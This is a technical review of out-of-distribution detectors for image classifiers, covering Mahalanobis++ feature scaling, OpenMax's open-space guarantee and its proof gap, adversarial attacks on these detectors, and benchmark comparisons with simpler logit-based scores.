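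The detector can wrongly accept plain images in this way. A black or single-coloured image contains little for the network to respond to, so it often produces small activations and a short feature vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The detector failed 10 tests on SwinV2 and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions.

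Length alone would not make a good detector either, because noise images tend to have short feature vectors, while natural photographs of unknown classes often have longer ones than ImageNet photographs do.

### Scaling every vector to length one

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its own length before computing the class centres, the covariance and the distances. The distances then depend only on the vectors' directions. With this change, the detector passed all 17 synthetic tests on both networks.

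The table shows the variance score and the share of NINCO photographs accepted, before and after scaling:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Variance score | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2 | 87.1% | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| DeiT3 | 86.7% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| Vision transformer, augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 87.6% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 30.3% → 22.4% |
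| Vision transformer, augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |

Scaling brings SwinV2 down to the level of the unscaled augreg transformer. It also spreads the detector's mistakes on known inputs over somewhat more classes. On SwinV2, the 5% of known pictures that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 afterwards. Random rejections would come from roughly 900.

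However, the variance score doesn't reliably predict which networks the plain detector will do poorly on, even though scaling improves both the score and detection on most of them. ConvNeXtV2 violates the shared-variance assumption nearly as badly as SwinV2, but the plain detector accepts about half as many unknown inputs on it. The augreg2 network has a much better variance score than SwinV2 but worse detection.

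Müller and Hein tested 44 networks on NINCO and four other sets of unknown photographs. On average, the detector accepted 42.5% of unknown inputs without scaling and 34.9% with it. Scaling helped on 41 of the networks. Two of the three exceptions are augreg transformers, whose feature lengths already needed little correction. Müller and Hein don't know why the augreg recipe produces such lengths.

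The other exception is a ResNet-50, where scaling lowered the share of near unknowns accepted from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised the share of far unknowns accepted from 32.2% to 43.0%. Length evidently helped to identify far unknowns on this network. Scaling removes that information, so the detector, like one that uses cosine distance, cannot distinguish the toy network's meaningless picture from the cat.

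Scaling also works well with other changes to the distance. *MahaVar* reports that on ImageNet, adding the variance of an input's distances to all class centres improved the plain detector substantially, but less than scaling did, and that using both worked best.

Feature length can have a physical cause. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* describes sensors placed between one and four metres from a gas source. The signal weakens with distance, so the same gas produces feature vectors of different lengths. With Euclidean distance and unscaled features, the 95th-percentile threshold differed markedly between the nearest and farthest positions tested, so a threshold set at one would have failed at the other. The full system standardises each feature, scales the vectors to length one and uses Mahalanobis distance. With it, the two thresholds differed by less than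 0.02.

Scaling contributed less to that system's accuracy than the choice of distance did. In a version built on a convolutional network, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.979. Adding unit-length scaling raised it to 0.983, and standardising each feature, with or without unit-length scaling, raised it to 0.985.

### Can the training data predict the result?

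Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, found that the product of two measures best predicts how well the detector will work, of the properties they examined in the known inputs' features. The first, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses distances to nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around a typical point. The second is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances in the shared covariance matrix, which describes how quickly those variances fall from the widest direction to the narrowest.

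The closer the product is to zero, the fewer unknown inputs the detector accepts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.72 for the relative distance, where 1 would mean that the product ranks the networks perfectly. These are strong correlations, but Janiak and colleagues examined many measures on only about twenty networks, so the combination that did best may do less well on new networks.

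Their explanation also fits the measure poorly. They argue that the detector needs compact classes with a steep slope when the data spread in few directions, but that a shallower slope is enough when the data spread in many. Yet for any given dimensionality, a shallower slope brings the product closer to zero, which predicts better detection. The product may be a useful warning sign even if nobody yet understands why it works.

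Janiak and colleagues also turned unit-length scaling into an adjustable version:

scaled feature vector = feature vector / length^β

The new length is the old one raised to the power 1 − β. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every vector has length one. With β = 0.5, vectors of lengths 4 and 9 become 2 and 3, so the difference shrinks but the order stays. With β = −1 they become 16 and 81, and with β = 2 they become 1/4 and 1/9, which reverses the order. Janiak and colleagues treat β = 1 as equivalent to Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++, but they whiten the features before scaling them, and Mahalanobis++ scales first.

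The best β varied widely between networks and between sets of unknown inputs. To choose β without using the test's unknown inputs, Janiak and colleagues trained a regression model to predict it from measures of the known inputs' features. For each of their five sets of unknown photographs, they trained the regression on the best values of β for the other four.

The results below are the shares of unknown inputs accepted, averaged over the test sets:

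| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Predicted β | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTV2, trained on ImageNet-21k | 43.6% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Large vision transformer, augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 23.9% | 22.9% |
| Average of 15 networks | 41.5% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% |

The second row agrees with Müller and Hein's finding that unit-length scaling makes detection worse on augreg transformers. The predicted β avoids that loss and beats both fixed settings on average, even though it misses the best value by an average of 0.72. That error is most of the distance from no scaling to unit length, so the exact value often can't matter much.

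A user with a new network may not get the same gain. The regression leaves out one set of unknown inputs at a time but keeps the same networks, so when it predicts β for a network, its training data already include the best values for that network on four other sets. The prediction itself uses only known inputs, as Janiak and colleagues say, but the regression must first be trained on unknown ones.

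### Do tighter classes help?

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found that centre loss made detection worse. Centre loss penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and its class centre during training, which packs each class more tightly. The result is unexpected, because tighter classes ought to help a detector that rejects inputs too far from a class centre.

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, then combined features from a middle layer and the last layer, scaled them to length one and computed Mahalanobis distances. A small additional network turned the distance, the similarity to the closest class centre and the softmax uncertainty into a final score. Ray trained it on known images, random noise and 5,000 pictures of house numbers kept separate from the test pictures.

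| | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.4% | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Without centre loss | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The difference in average AUROC is 0.012, and each row comes from a single training run. Ray repeated only the version with centre loss. Over five runs, its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The single run without centre loss scored higher than all five, but if both versions vary this much, a gap of 0.012 between two runs would not be unusual. The result suggests that centre loss doesn't help here, but it is weak evidence that centre loss does harm.

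Ray offers two explanations but tests neither. Tight clusters may leave less room between classes for unknown inputs to stand out, or compressing the features may make the covariance matrix unstable. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Ray's own measurements, in which centre loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5. Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of within-class spread, so by that measure the classes moved apart.

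A simpler possibility is that centre loss also pulls unknown inputs towards the class centres, because they pass through the same network even though the loss acts only on training pictures. Suppose the known inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an unknown input lies 3 units from the centre, at a Mahalanobis distance of 3. If training halves the standard deviation and the unknown input doesn't move, its distance doubles to 6. If training also moves the unknown input to 1 unit from the centre, its distance falls to 2. Centre loss penalises variation within a class in every direction, including the narrow directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful for detecting house numbers. If the network learns to suppress variation in those directions, it may do so for unknown inputs as well.

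Compact classes have helped in other work, including Zhang and colleagues' WiFi system, where essentially the same penalty improved OpenMax. The type of distance may explain part of the disagreement. Standard OpenMax doesn't divide by the spread of the data, so packing the classes more tightly makes known and unknown inputs easier to tell apart. The Mahalanobis distance already adjusts for spread, so tighter classes help it less. These studies report no experiment that compares the two distances on the same networks with and without the penalty, and their tasks differ in many other ways.

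Müller and Hein report a more extreme case of a training loss affecting the detector. One of their ResNet-50s was trained with a contrastive loss, which makes the vectors for pictures of the same class point in similar directions. The plain Mahalanobis detector accepted 95.5% of unknown inputs on this network, and scaling the vectors reduced that to 44.5%. The loss doesn't constrain the vectors' lengths, which would explain why scaling helped so much.

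### A filter that makes recordings look more normal

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) reports a failure that may have the same cause as the one on black images. EEG recordings measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk trained one network to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones and another to diagnose dementia. They then altered the test recordings, for example by swapping channels or filtering out some frequencies, and checked whether detectors could distinguish them from the originals. The altered recordings still belong to known classes, but they can cause wrong diagnoses.

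The Mahalanobis detector recognised some of the changes well. When Bomatter and Gouk measured the voltages against a different reference electrode, its AUROC was 0.851 on the first dataset and 0.925 on the second. But with a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, it did worse than chance:

| Filter removes frequencies below | Normal or abnormal | Dementia diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 0.348 | 0.263 |
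| 4 Hz | 0.321 | 0.252 |
| 8 Hz | 0.285 | 0.153 |

An AUROC of 0.153 means that in about 85% of random pairs, the filtered recording was closer to a class centre than the unfiltered one. The recordings appeared more "known" as the filter removed more of the signal.

Bomatter and Gouk don't establish why, but short feature vectors are a plausible explanation. Slow waves make up much of an EEG signal's strength, so removing them would weaken the signal and could shrink the activations, as with a black image. A low-pass filter, which removes fast waves, weakens the signal less, and the AUROC with that filter stayed between 0.50 and 0.54.

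Another of their results is also consistent with shorter feature vectors. The energy score, a detector that flags inputs whose logits are low overall, reached AUROCs of 0.684 and 0.792 for the 8 Hz high-pass filter, so the filtered recordings tended to have lower logits. But a change in the vectors' direction could also lower the logits. The filter might instead remove differences between patients, moving all the recordings towards the middle of their class. Measuring the feature lengths before and after filtering, and repeating the test with unit-length vectors, would help distinguish between these explanations.

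### What this means for a Weibull curve

Müller and Hein did not fit Weibull curves, so the consequences for OpenMax-style calibration must be inferred. The clearest is that if a black image's short feature vector lies closer to a class centre than a typical member's does, no choice of tail size will make the curve reject the image.

Heavy tails cause a different problem by making the Weibull curve begin too far from the centre. Take a class of 1,300 pictures with 1,024 features, in which one picture in ten deviates from the centre twice as much as the rest. These unusual pictures inflate the covariance, so the ordinary pictures lie at a distance of about 28 and the unusual ones at about 56. The curve is fitted to the 20 largest distances, which all come from unusual pictures and begin at about 57. An unknown input that deviates 1.5 times as much as the ordinary pictures lies at 42, far outside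 the ordinary group, but gets a Weibull score of 0. Without the unusual pictures, the curve would begin at about 33.5, and the same input would lie at 48 and score almost 1.

A percentile threshold wouldn't solve this, because the 95th percentile of the class is also about 56. If the unusual pictures stand out only because their feature vectors are longer, scaling would move them back among the others, and either threshold could then reject the unknown input.

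Scaling should also reduce the benefit of fitting a separate curve to each class, because it makes the classes' spreads more similar in most of the networks that Müller and Hein measured. But even after scaling, a class's variance on SwinV2 typically differs from the shared variance by about 35%, so thresholds for individual classes may still be worthwhile. To detect abnormal tissue, *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) scales the feature vectors to length one, measures the distance to the centre of the predicted class, and sets a threshold for each class, without fitting a Weibull curve.

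Scaling feature vectors to length one gives the Mahalanobis distance a calculable upper limit, because two such vectors are never more than 2 units apart. That limit is usually too far above typical distances to help, so scaling doesn't settle which tail model to use. If the smallest variance among 1,024 directions is 0.00001, the limit is about 630, while typical distances are around 32.

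## What does the formal guarantee cover, and does it hold against an attacker?

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax paper includes a theorem that the method accepts inputs only within a limited distance of the training data. Softmax has no such limit, since its confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from that data. However, the theorem's proof has a gap, and even a sound version would give little protection against an attacker.

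### Open space and scores that fade with distance

Open space is the region far from all training data, and open space risk is the risk of assigning known labels there. To make this precise, Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, draw a small ball of radius r around every training example of a class and one large ball around all of them. Open space is the part of the large ball outside the small ones. For a classifier that simply accepts or rejects each point:

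open space risk = volume of open space assigned to the class / total volume assigned to the class

If a classifier labels an area of 50 as "cat" and only 10 of that lies within r of a cat picture, the risk is 40/50 = 0.8.

The formula does not specify how large r should be or in which space to measure it. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) identifies defining open space as a central difficulty in using the theory. Geng and colleagues call the formula a qualitative description because nothing is known about the unknown classes during training.

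Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced the other idea behind the theorem, the compact abating probability, in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). It is a class score that falls as a point moves away from the known data and reaches zero beyond some range. The Nearest Non-Outlier classifier in Bendale and Boult's earlier paper scores an input in proportion to 1 − distance/limit. With a limit of 5, an input at a distance of 1 from a class centre gets 0.8 and an input at 4 gets 0.2. The classifier rejects everything beyond 5, so it accepts only inputs within a ball around each centre.

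### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that a deep network with OpenMax in place of softmax "provides an open set recognition function". In other words, a threshold on the probability of "unknown" can keep the open space risk low. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. The Weibull score rises with distance from the class centre, so one minus the score falls. This gives each class an abating score. It never quite reaches zero, but any positive threshold cuts it off at a finite distance.
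2. OpenMax's probabilities are a weighted, monotonic transformation of these scores.
3. By a theorem in the earlier paper, a threshold can reduce the open space risk of a weighted sum of abating scores to any desired level, including zero. Each score accepts a bounded region, and finitely many bounded regions together are still bounded.
4. A second theorem extends this to features that have undergone a linear transformation.

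Step 2 is wrong. The theorem used in step 3 requires fixed weights between 0 and 1, but OpenMax multiplies the Weibull scores by the logits, which change with every input and can be negative. Suppose an input has logits of 10, −10 and −30, α is 3, and the input is so far from every centre that all its Weibull scores are practically 1:

| | Logit | Share removed | Revised logit | Passed to "unknown" |
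|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Class 2 | −10 | 2/3 | −3.33 | −6.67 |
| Class 3 | −30 | 1/3 | −20 | −10 |

The unknown logit is −6.67, so OpenMax accepts the input as class 1 with 96.4% probability and gives "unknown" only 0.1%. Multiplying all three logits by 10 moves the input about ten times farther out, and the probability of class 1 rises to nearly 100%. The accepted region therefore extends to infinity, and no useful threshold on the "unknown" probability would bound it.

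This example uses the formula in the released code. The paper's formula also fails, because it barely changes the logits of distant inputs.

The theorem's conclusion holds when the α highest logits are all positive. Far from every centre, "unknown" then receives the full top logit plus a share of the others, so no known class can score higher. In a network with many classes, the α highest logits are likely, but not certain, to all be positive.

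Subtracting the lowest logit from all of them before the revision would fix the proof, except for exact ties. In the example, the logits become 40, 20 and 0, the unknown logit becomes 53.3, and OpenMax rejects the input. But the subtraction also makes the runner-up logits more positive, which raises the unknown logit for valid inputs and can cause more false rejections.

A simpler fix is to skip the logit revision and reject any input whose Weibull score for the predicted class exceeds a limit. Step 1 is then enough to show that the accepted region is bounded, because the region lies inside a finite number of balls. The plain Mahalanobis detector's accepted region is also bounded, because it consists of a finite number of ellipsoids, one around each class centre.

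### Distances that leave open space unprotected

The guarantee also depends on which distance measure is used. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property. A threshold on the angle to a class centre defines an unbounded cone, so an input can be arbitrarily far from the centre and still be accepted.

Bisgin and colleagues tested a version of OpenMax that uses cosine distance alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In pytorch-ood, users can set the weight of the Euclidean distance to zero, but then the bound no longer applies.

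Two of the improved Mahalanobis detectors also lose the bound on the accepted region. Scaling every feature vector to length one removes length from the score, so the accepted region is again made of cones. The relative Mahalanobis distance leaves out every direction that doesn't separate the class centres, so an input can move any distance along them without changing its score. Both changes improved detection on many networks, so a detector can work better in practice even though its accepted region is unbounded.

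### A bound on logits is not a bound on pictures

Bendale and Boult claim the bound only for the space where OpenMax measures distance, which is logit space in the original method. The second theorem in their earlier paper is meant to extend such a bound to the space before a linear transformation, but a small example shows that the theorem guarantees little there when the transformation discards dimensions.

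Suppose a plane has one training example at the origin, with r = 1 and a large ball of radius 10. The detector uses only the horizontal coordinate and accepts values between −1 and 1. On that line, it accepts nothing farther than r from the training example, but in the plane it accepts a strip 2 units wide and about 20 long, 92% of which is open space. The theorem avoids this contradiction by also projecting open space onto the line. That projection covers the whole line, including the training example, so only a detector that accepts nothing has zero risk.

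Real networks discard many dimensions. The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits. The earlier layers aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Their ReLU units also discard information, so very different pictures can produce the same output.

*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that only a few shallow models have scores that fall in every direction away from the data. It redefines open space for deep networks as the points that activate a class less than its known training examples do, by some margin. This definition is easier to apply, but it excludes the problem that OpenMax was meant to solve, because a fooling image with a very high activation would not count as open space, however far it lies from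 the training data.

### A bounded region can still be large and full of unknowns

Volume is a poor measure of risk in high dimensions. In a space of 1,000 logits, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 21,000. A detector that accepts a ball of radius r around a single training example has an open space risk of zero. Increasing the radius to 1.01 × r raises that risk to 99.995%, even though the detector would make nearly the same decisions on real pictures.

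The definition also measures distance from training examples, while OpenMax measures it from class centres. In the earlier example with 2,048 Gaussian features, even the training example closest to its class centre would be about 43 units away. If r were smaller than that, the centre would be in open space, although OpenMax treats it as the most typical point of the class.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Bendale and Boult warn that at the threshold with zero open space risk, a classifier may have little or no ability to recognise new members of its classes. A detector that rejects everything meets the requirement. A low open space risk also doesn't prevent errors such as OpenMax labelling a subway train a streetcar, because an unknown input whose features overlap with those of a known class is not in open space.

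### How hard is it to imitate a class?

Adversarial images differ only slightly from real pictures, so even a perfect bound in pixel space would not exclude them. Partly for this reason, Bendale and Boult measured open space risk inside the network, where they hoped adversarial images would be outliers.

OpenMax's developers argue that to get past it, an attacker must raise one logit while keeping the logits of the other 999 classes in the right proportions. In one example, tiny changes to a photograph of a hammerhead shark made softmax label it a scuba diver with a probability of 0.32. OpenMax rejected the image, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.49. After they blurred the image slightly, OpenMax recognised the hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

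Bendale and Boult concede that this defence fails when the target class is similar to the real one. If an attacker alters an image of a hammerhead so that it is classified as a great white shark, the two classes' logit patterns are too similar for OpenMax to reject the image. They left adversarial images out of their main experiment because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. Most random pairs would be dissimilar enough for OpenMax to reject the images easily, but it would accept most images made from the closest pairs.

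The argument also assumes that matching 1,000 logits is difficult. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with attacks designed for OpenMax. They started from eight photographs, two fooling images and two images of random noise, and tried to turn each into every other known class. One kind of attack aimed only for a high score for the target class. The other aimed for the target's class centre. These are the average success rates over the 12 starting images:

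| Attack aimed at | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for the target class | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| The target's class centre | 98.3% | 98.3% |

OpenMax gave some protection against the simpler attack, which failed for about one target in five, but none against the second. Both attacks made almost invisible changes to the photographs. The second attack aims directly at the point that OpenMax treats as most typical of the class, so it succeeds without entering open space, and a correct version of the theorem would not prevent it.

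Some successful attack images had low probabilities. OpenMax recognised one stingray image with 92.2% probability but labelled the altered version a goldfish with only 28.9%, which a threshold of 0.3 would have rejected. However, each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so these figures don't show how high the probability could have gone. Keeping the class centres secret may not help, because Rozsa and colleagues expect that an attacker could do just as well with the average of a few correctly classified images.

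### Attacks on Mahalanobis detectors

The paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector also proposed it for detecting adversarial attacks. An attacker who knows the detector can target the distance itself. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this on a large vision transformer trained to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. He changed each pixel value of the unknown images by at most 1/255 of its range, which is the smallest step in an ordinary image file:

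| Detector | Unknown inputs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | house numbers | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | house numbers | 0.972 | 0.432 |

In four of the five tests, the altered unknown images usually looked more "known" to the detector than real members of the known classes. Far unknowns were no harder to disguise than near ones, even though the detector had separated far unknowns from known images almost perfectly before the attack. An attacker could also make a detector reject valid inputs. A tiny change to a picture of a crab, a known class, gave it a distance typical of unknown images.

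The relative distance resisted altered CIFAR-10 images much better than the plain one, even though only the plain detector has a bounded accepted region. A bounded region and resistance to attack are evidently different properties.

Averaging the scores of two networks helped too. Under attack, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.56 on one network, 0.55 on the other, and 0.69 when their scores were averaged. Averaging the relative distance scores gave 0.79. These results come from 128 altered images and one simple attack with an arbitrarily chosen step size, so a stronger attack could lower them.

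The attack did far less damage when Fort could change only the original 32 × 32 pixels, before the software enlarged the image to 384 × 384. The plain detector's AUROC then fell only to 0.931. But the enlarged image has 144 times as many pixels, and a system that takes full-size photographs lets an attacker change that many.

### What the guarantee is worth

For accidental unknowns, a bounded accepted region helps reject inputs with extreme feature vectors, such as the meaningless picture in the toy network. A plain distance limit bounds the region more reliably than OpenMax's full calculation. Users still have to measure on examples what share of ordinary unknown inputs a detector will accept, because the bound doesn't give that share.

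The guarantee offers almost no protection against an attacker, who can craft inputs that fall inside the accepted region. A Weibull curve can't change this, because an input near a class centre gets a low score whatever the curve's shape. In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Cruz and colleagues write that open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but they call current techniques "genuinely insufficient" for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. Boult also co-authored OpenMax and its theorem.

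## How do these methods compare with simpler scores and newer rivals?

OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector must process the training data before they can score an input. Several rivals don't need this step because they use only the logits. Others still use the training data but compare an input with individual examples instead of class centres.

### The rival scores

The usual baseline is the top softmax probability. The maximum logit score skips softmax and takes the largest logit as it is. The energy score uses all the logits:

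energy score = log(exp(first logit) + exp(second logit) + … + exp(last logit))

Maximum logit and energy both keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In the toy network, the cat picture has logits of 4, 2 and 1, which give a maximum of 4 and an energy of 4.17. The picture halfway between cat and dog, with logits of 5, 5 and 0, gets 5 and 5.70, so neither score rejects it just because two known classes compete. But these scores work only if unknown inputs produce weak logits, and the meaningless picture, with logits of 12, 6 and 3, gets 12 on both and so looks more "known" than the cat picture.

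The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th closest training example. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, which, according to *MahaVar*, is why it was introduced.

Like OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) fits Weibull curves to distances, but it uses distances between classes. For each training picture, it fits a curve to the distances to the closest pictures of other classes. A new input's score is close to 1 near the training picture and falls towards 0 as its distance from that picture approaches that of the other classes. The input's score for a class is the highest score from any of that class's training pictures.

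Suppose a cat picture gives an input at distance d a score of exp(−(d/0.3)⁴). The score is then 0.99 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at 0.3, and almost 0 at 0.5. OpenMax's limits for a class depend on how widely its own members spread, while the EVM's depend on where the other classes are. The EVM therefore gives a class with no close neighbours a large region, which may contain unknown inputs.

### Three tests on ImageNet

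Bisgin and colleagues compared OpenMax with the top softmax probability, the maximum logit, the EVM and PROSER, which retrains the network using blends of two known classes' features as stand-ins for unknown inputs. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on parts of ImageNet. In two of the three tests, the known classes were dog breeds. The unknown inputs were objects (vehicles, food and devices) in one of these tests and other four-legged animals in the other. The third test used mixed classes, with known and unknown classes from the same broad groups.

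The table shows the results with ordinary training. "Correct" is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 1% of unknown inputs.

| | Dogs against objects: AUROC | Correct | Dogs against other animals: AUROC | Correct | Mixed classes: AUROC | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.881 | 31.9% | 0.773 | 18.9% | 0.801 | – |
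| Maximum logit | 0.969 | 50.3% | 0.852 | 28.0% | 0.836 | 21.1% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 55.4% | 0.759 | 17.3% | 0.810 | – |
| EVM | 0.916 | 30.7% | 0.820 | 18.9% | 0.815 | 18.2% |
| PROSER | 0.880 | – | 0.798 | 22.3% | 0.795 | 24.6% |

A dash means that the method gives its maximum score to so many unknown inputs that no threshold can bring acceptance down to 1%.

OpenMax's lead on dogs against objects at the 1% limit disappears against other animals, where it does worse than the maximum logit on both measures and falls slightly behind the top softmax probability. But at a limit of 0.1%, it beats the maximum logit by 8.3% to 4.3%. In the mixed test, all five methods perform similarly at a limit of 10%, classifying between 51.8% and 54.6% of known inputs correctly.

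Bisgin and colleagues explain this by the distances each method uses. OpenMax uses only distances within a class, so it handles unknown inputs that lie far from every class but loses its advantage when they lie close to one. The EVM uses other known classes as substitutes for unknown inputs, and these substitutes may be poor. The comparison also favours OpenMax somewhat, because its settings were chosen using examples of inputs to reject, while the maximum logit has no settings.

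### Training on examples of what to reject

Bisgin and colleagues repeated the tests with networks also trained on negative examples, which are pictures from classes the system should reject. For dogs against objects, the negatives were other four-legged animals. One kind of network had an extra "garbage" class for the negatives. The other used the entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues, which trains the network to give every known class the same probability for a negative.

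These are the shares of known inputs classified correctly for dogs against objects, with 1% of unknown inputs accepted:

| | Ordinary training | Garbage class | Entropic open-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 31.9% | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Maximum logit | 50.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| OpenMax | 55.4% | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| EVM | 30.7% | 20.4% | 3.1% |
| PROSER | – | 25.7% | 49.3% |

OpenMax with the entropic loss did best. At the stricter 0.1% limit it still led, with 36.2% to PROSER's 33.9%, and the maximum logit fell to 21.1%. The entropic loss greatly improved PROSER's results but made the EVM's much worse at the 1% limit.

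The entropic loss helped mostly with the negative classes that the networks had trained on. On new pictures of those classes, it raised the result for the top softmax probability from 19.1% to 60.5%. On vehicles, food and devices, which the networks had never seen, the gain was only 9 percentage points.

Negative training also narrowed the gap between methods in the harder tests. With the entropic loss and 1% of unknown inputs accepted, OpenMax classified 26.5% of known inputs correctly against other animals and 29.1% in the mixed test, compared with 23.1% and 29.4% for the top softmax probability. The networks' accuracy on known classes fell slightly in both tests, from 68.3% to 66.4% and from 77.7% to 76.3%. When known and unknown classes are similar, choosing good negatives seems to matter more than adding OpenMax.

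### Is a good classifier enough?

In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues argued that a well-trained classifier with a simple score rivals methods built specially for unknown inputs. They recommended the maximum logit as the score.

In all three of Bisgin and colleagues' tests, the maximum logit had the highest AUROC, though not always with the same training method. This supports the case for simpler scores, but not at strict thresholds, where OpenMax clearly did better at separating dogs from objects.

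Later work also limits the other half of the claim, that a better classifier is a better detector. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report that Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blended pictures.

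A simple score may work for one choice of known classes and fail for another, even with the same network design and dataset. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a small network on radar images of five of ten types of military vehicle and tested it on all ten. The top softmax probability separated the known from the unknown types fairly well. When they trained on the other five types instead, the two groups overlapped much more. Lee and Kim expect detectors that use feature vectors to be similarly sensitive to the choice of known classes.

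### Which scores do best now?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They looked for the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best.

On VGG-13, a convolutional network, the maximum logit and energy were most consistently the best scores for detecting unknowns that resembled the known classes. For less similar unknowns, the best scores were those that compare a feature vector with typical class directions or with the boundaries between classes. On vision transformers, the best scores for less similar unknowns were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing the feature vector from a few principal directions.

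Scaling feature vectors to length one, as Mahalanobis++ does, improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers, but the scaled version still rarely reached the leading group on these small-image datasets. Keeping only the principal directions with the most variance improved the plain detector in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but not enough to reach the leading group.

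The results were different on ImageNet, where Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 networks against eight sets of unknown images, giving 376 cases. Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 scores in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain Mahalanobis detector was best in only 6%.

Being best most often didn't make Mahalanobis++ the safest choice. Their measure, the AUGRC, averages the share of inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong as the threshold varies, so lower is better. The table shows how far each score was from the best one in the same case, on average:

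| Score | Average shortfall in AUGRC |
|---|---|
| NNGuide | 0.0046 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.0072 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.0160 |

NNGuide weights the energy score by an input's similarity to its nearest training examples. It had the smallest average shortfall of any single score, so Mahalanobis++ must do badly in some of the cases it doesn't win. How well Mahalanobis++ does depends partly on the type of network. It was the best single choice for the ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt families, but not for the ResNet-50s.

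Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict suitable scores from the geometry of a network's training features, without using unknown inputs. Their method produces a shortlist of about eight scores, which they judge by its best member. On ImageNet, the average shortfall was 0.00105 for the predicted shortlists and 0.00125 for random shortlists of the same size. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having several scores to choose from, and a user would still have to find the best one on the list.

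The hardest current test uses mislabelled ImageNet images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. It found that 962 did show a known class, 980 were too ambiguous to use, and 655 showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray. More than half of those 655 show close relatives of the class on their original label.

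In a comparison of 21 detectors on eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was the best detector on six of the networks. When detectors were set to accept 95% of known inputs, the lowest share of unknown inputs accepted was 64.4%. The relative version achieved this on DINOv3, a very large network pretrained without labels, and led the next-best detector by 2.8 percentage points. On a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2% of unknown inputs.

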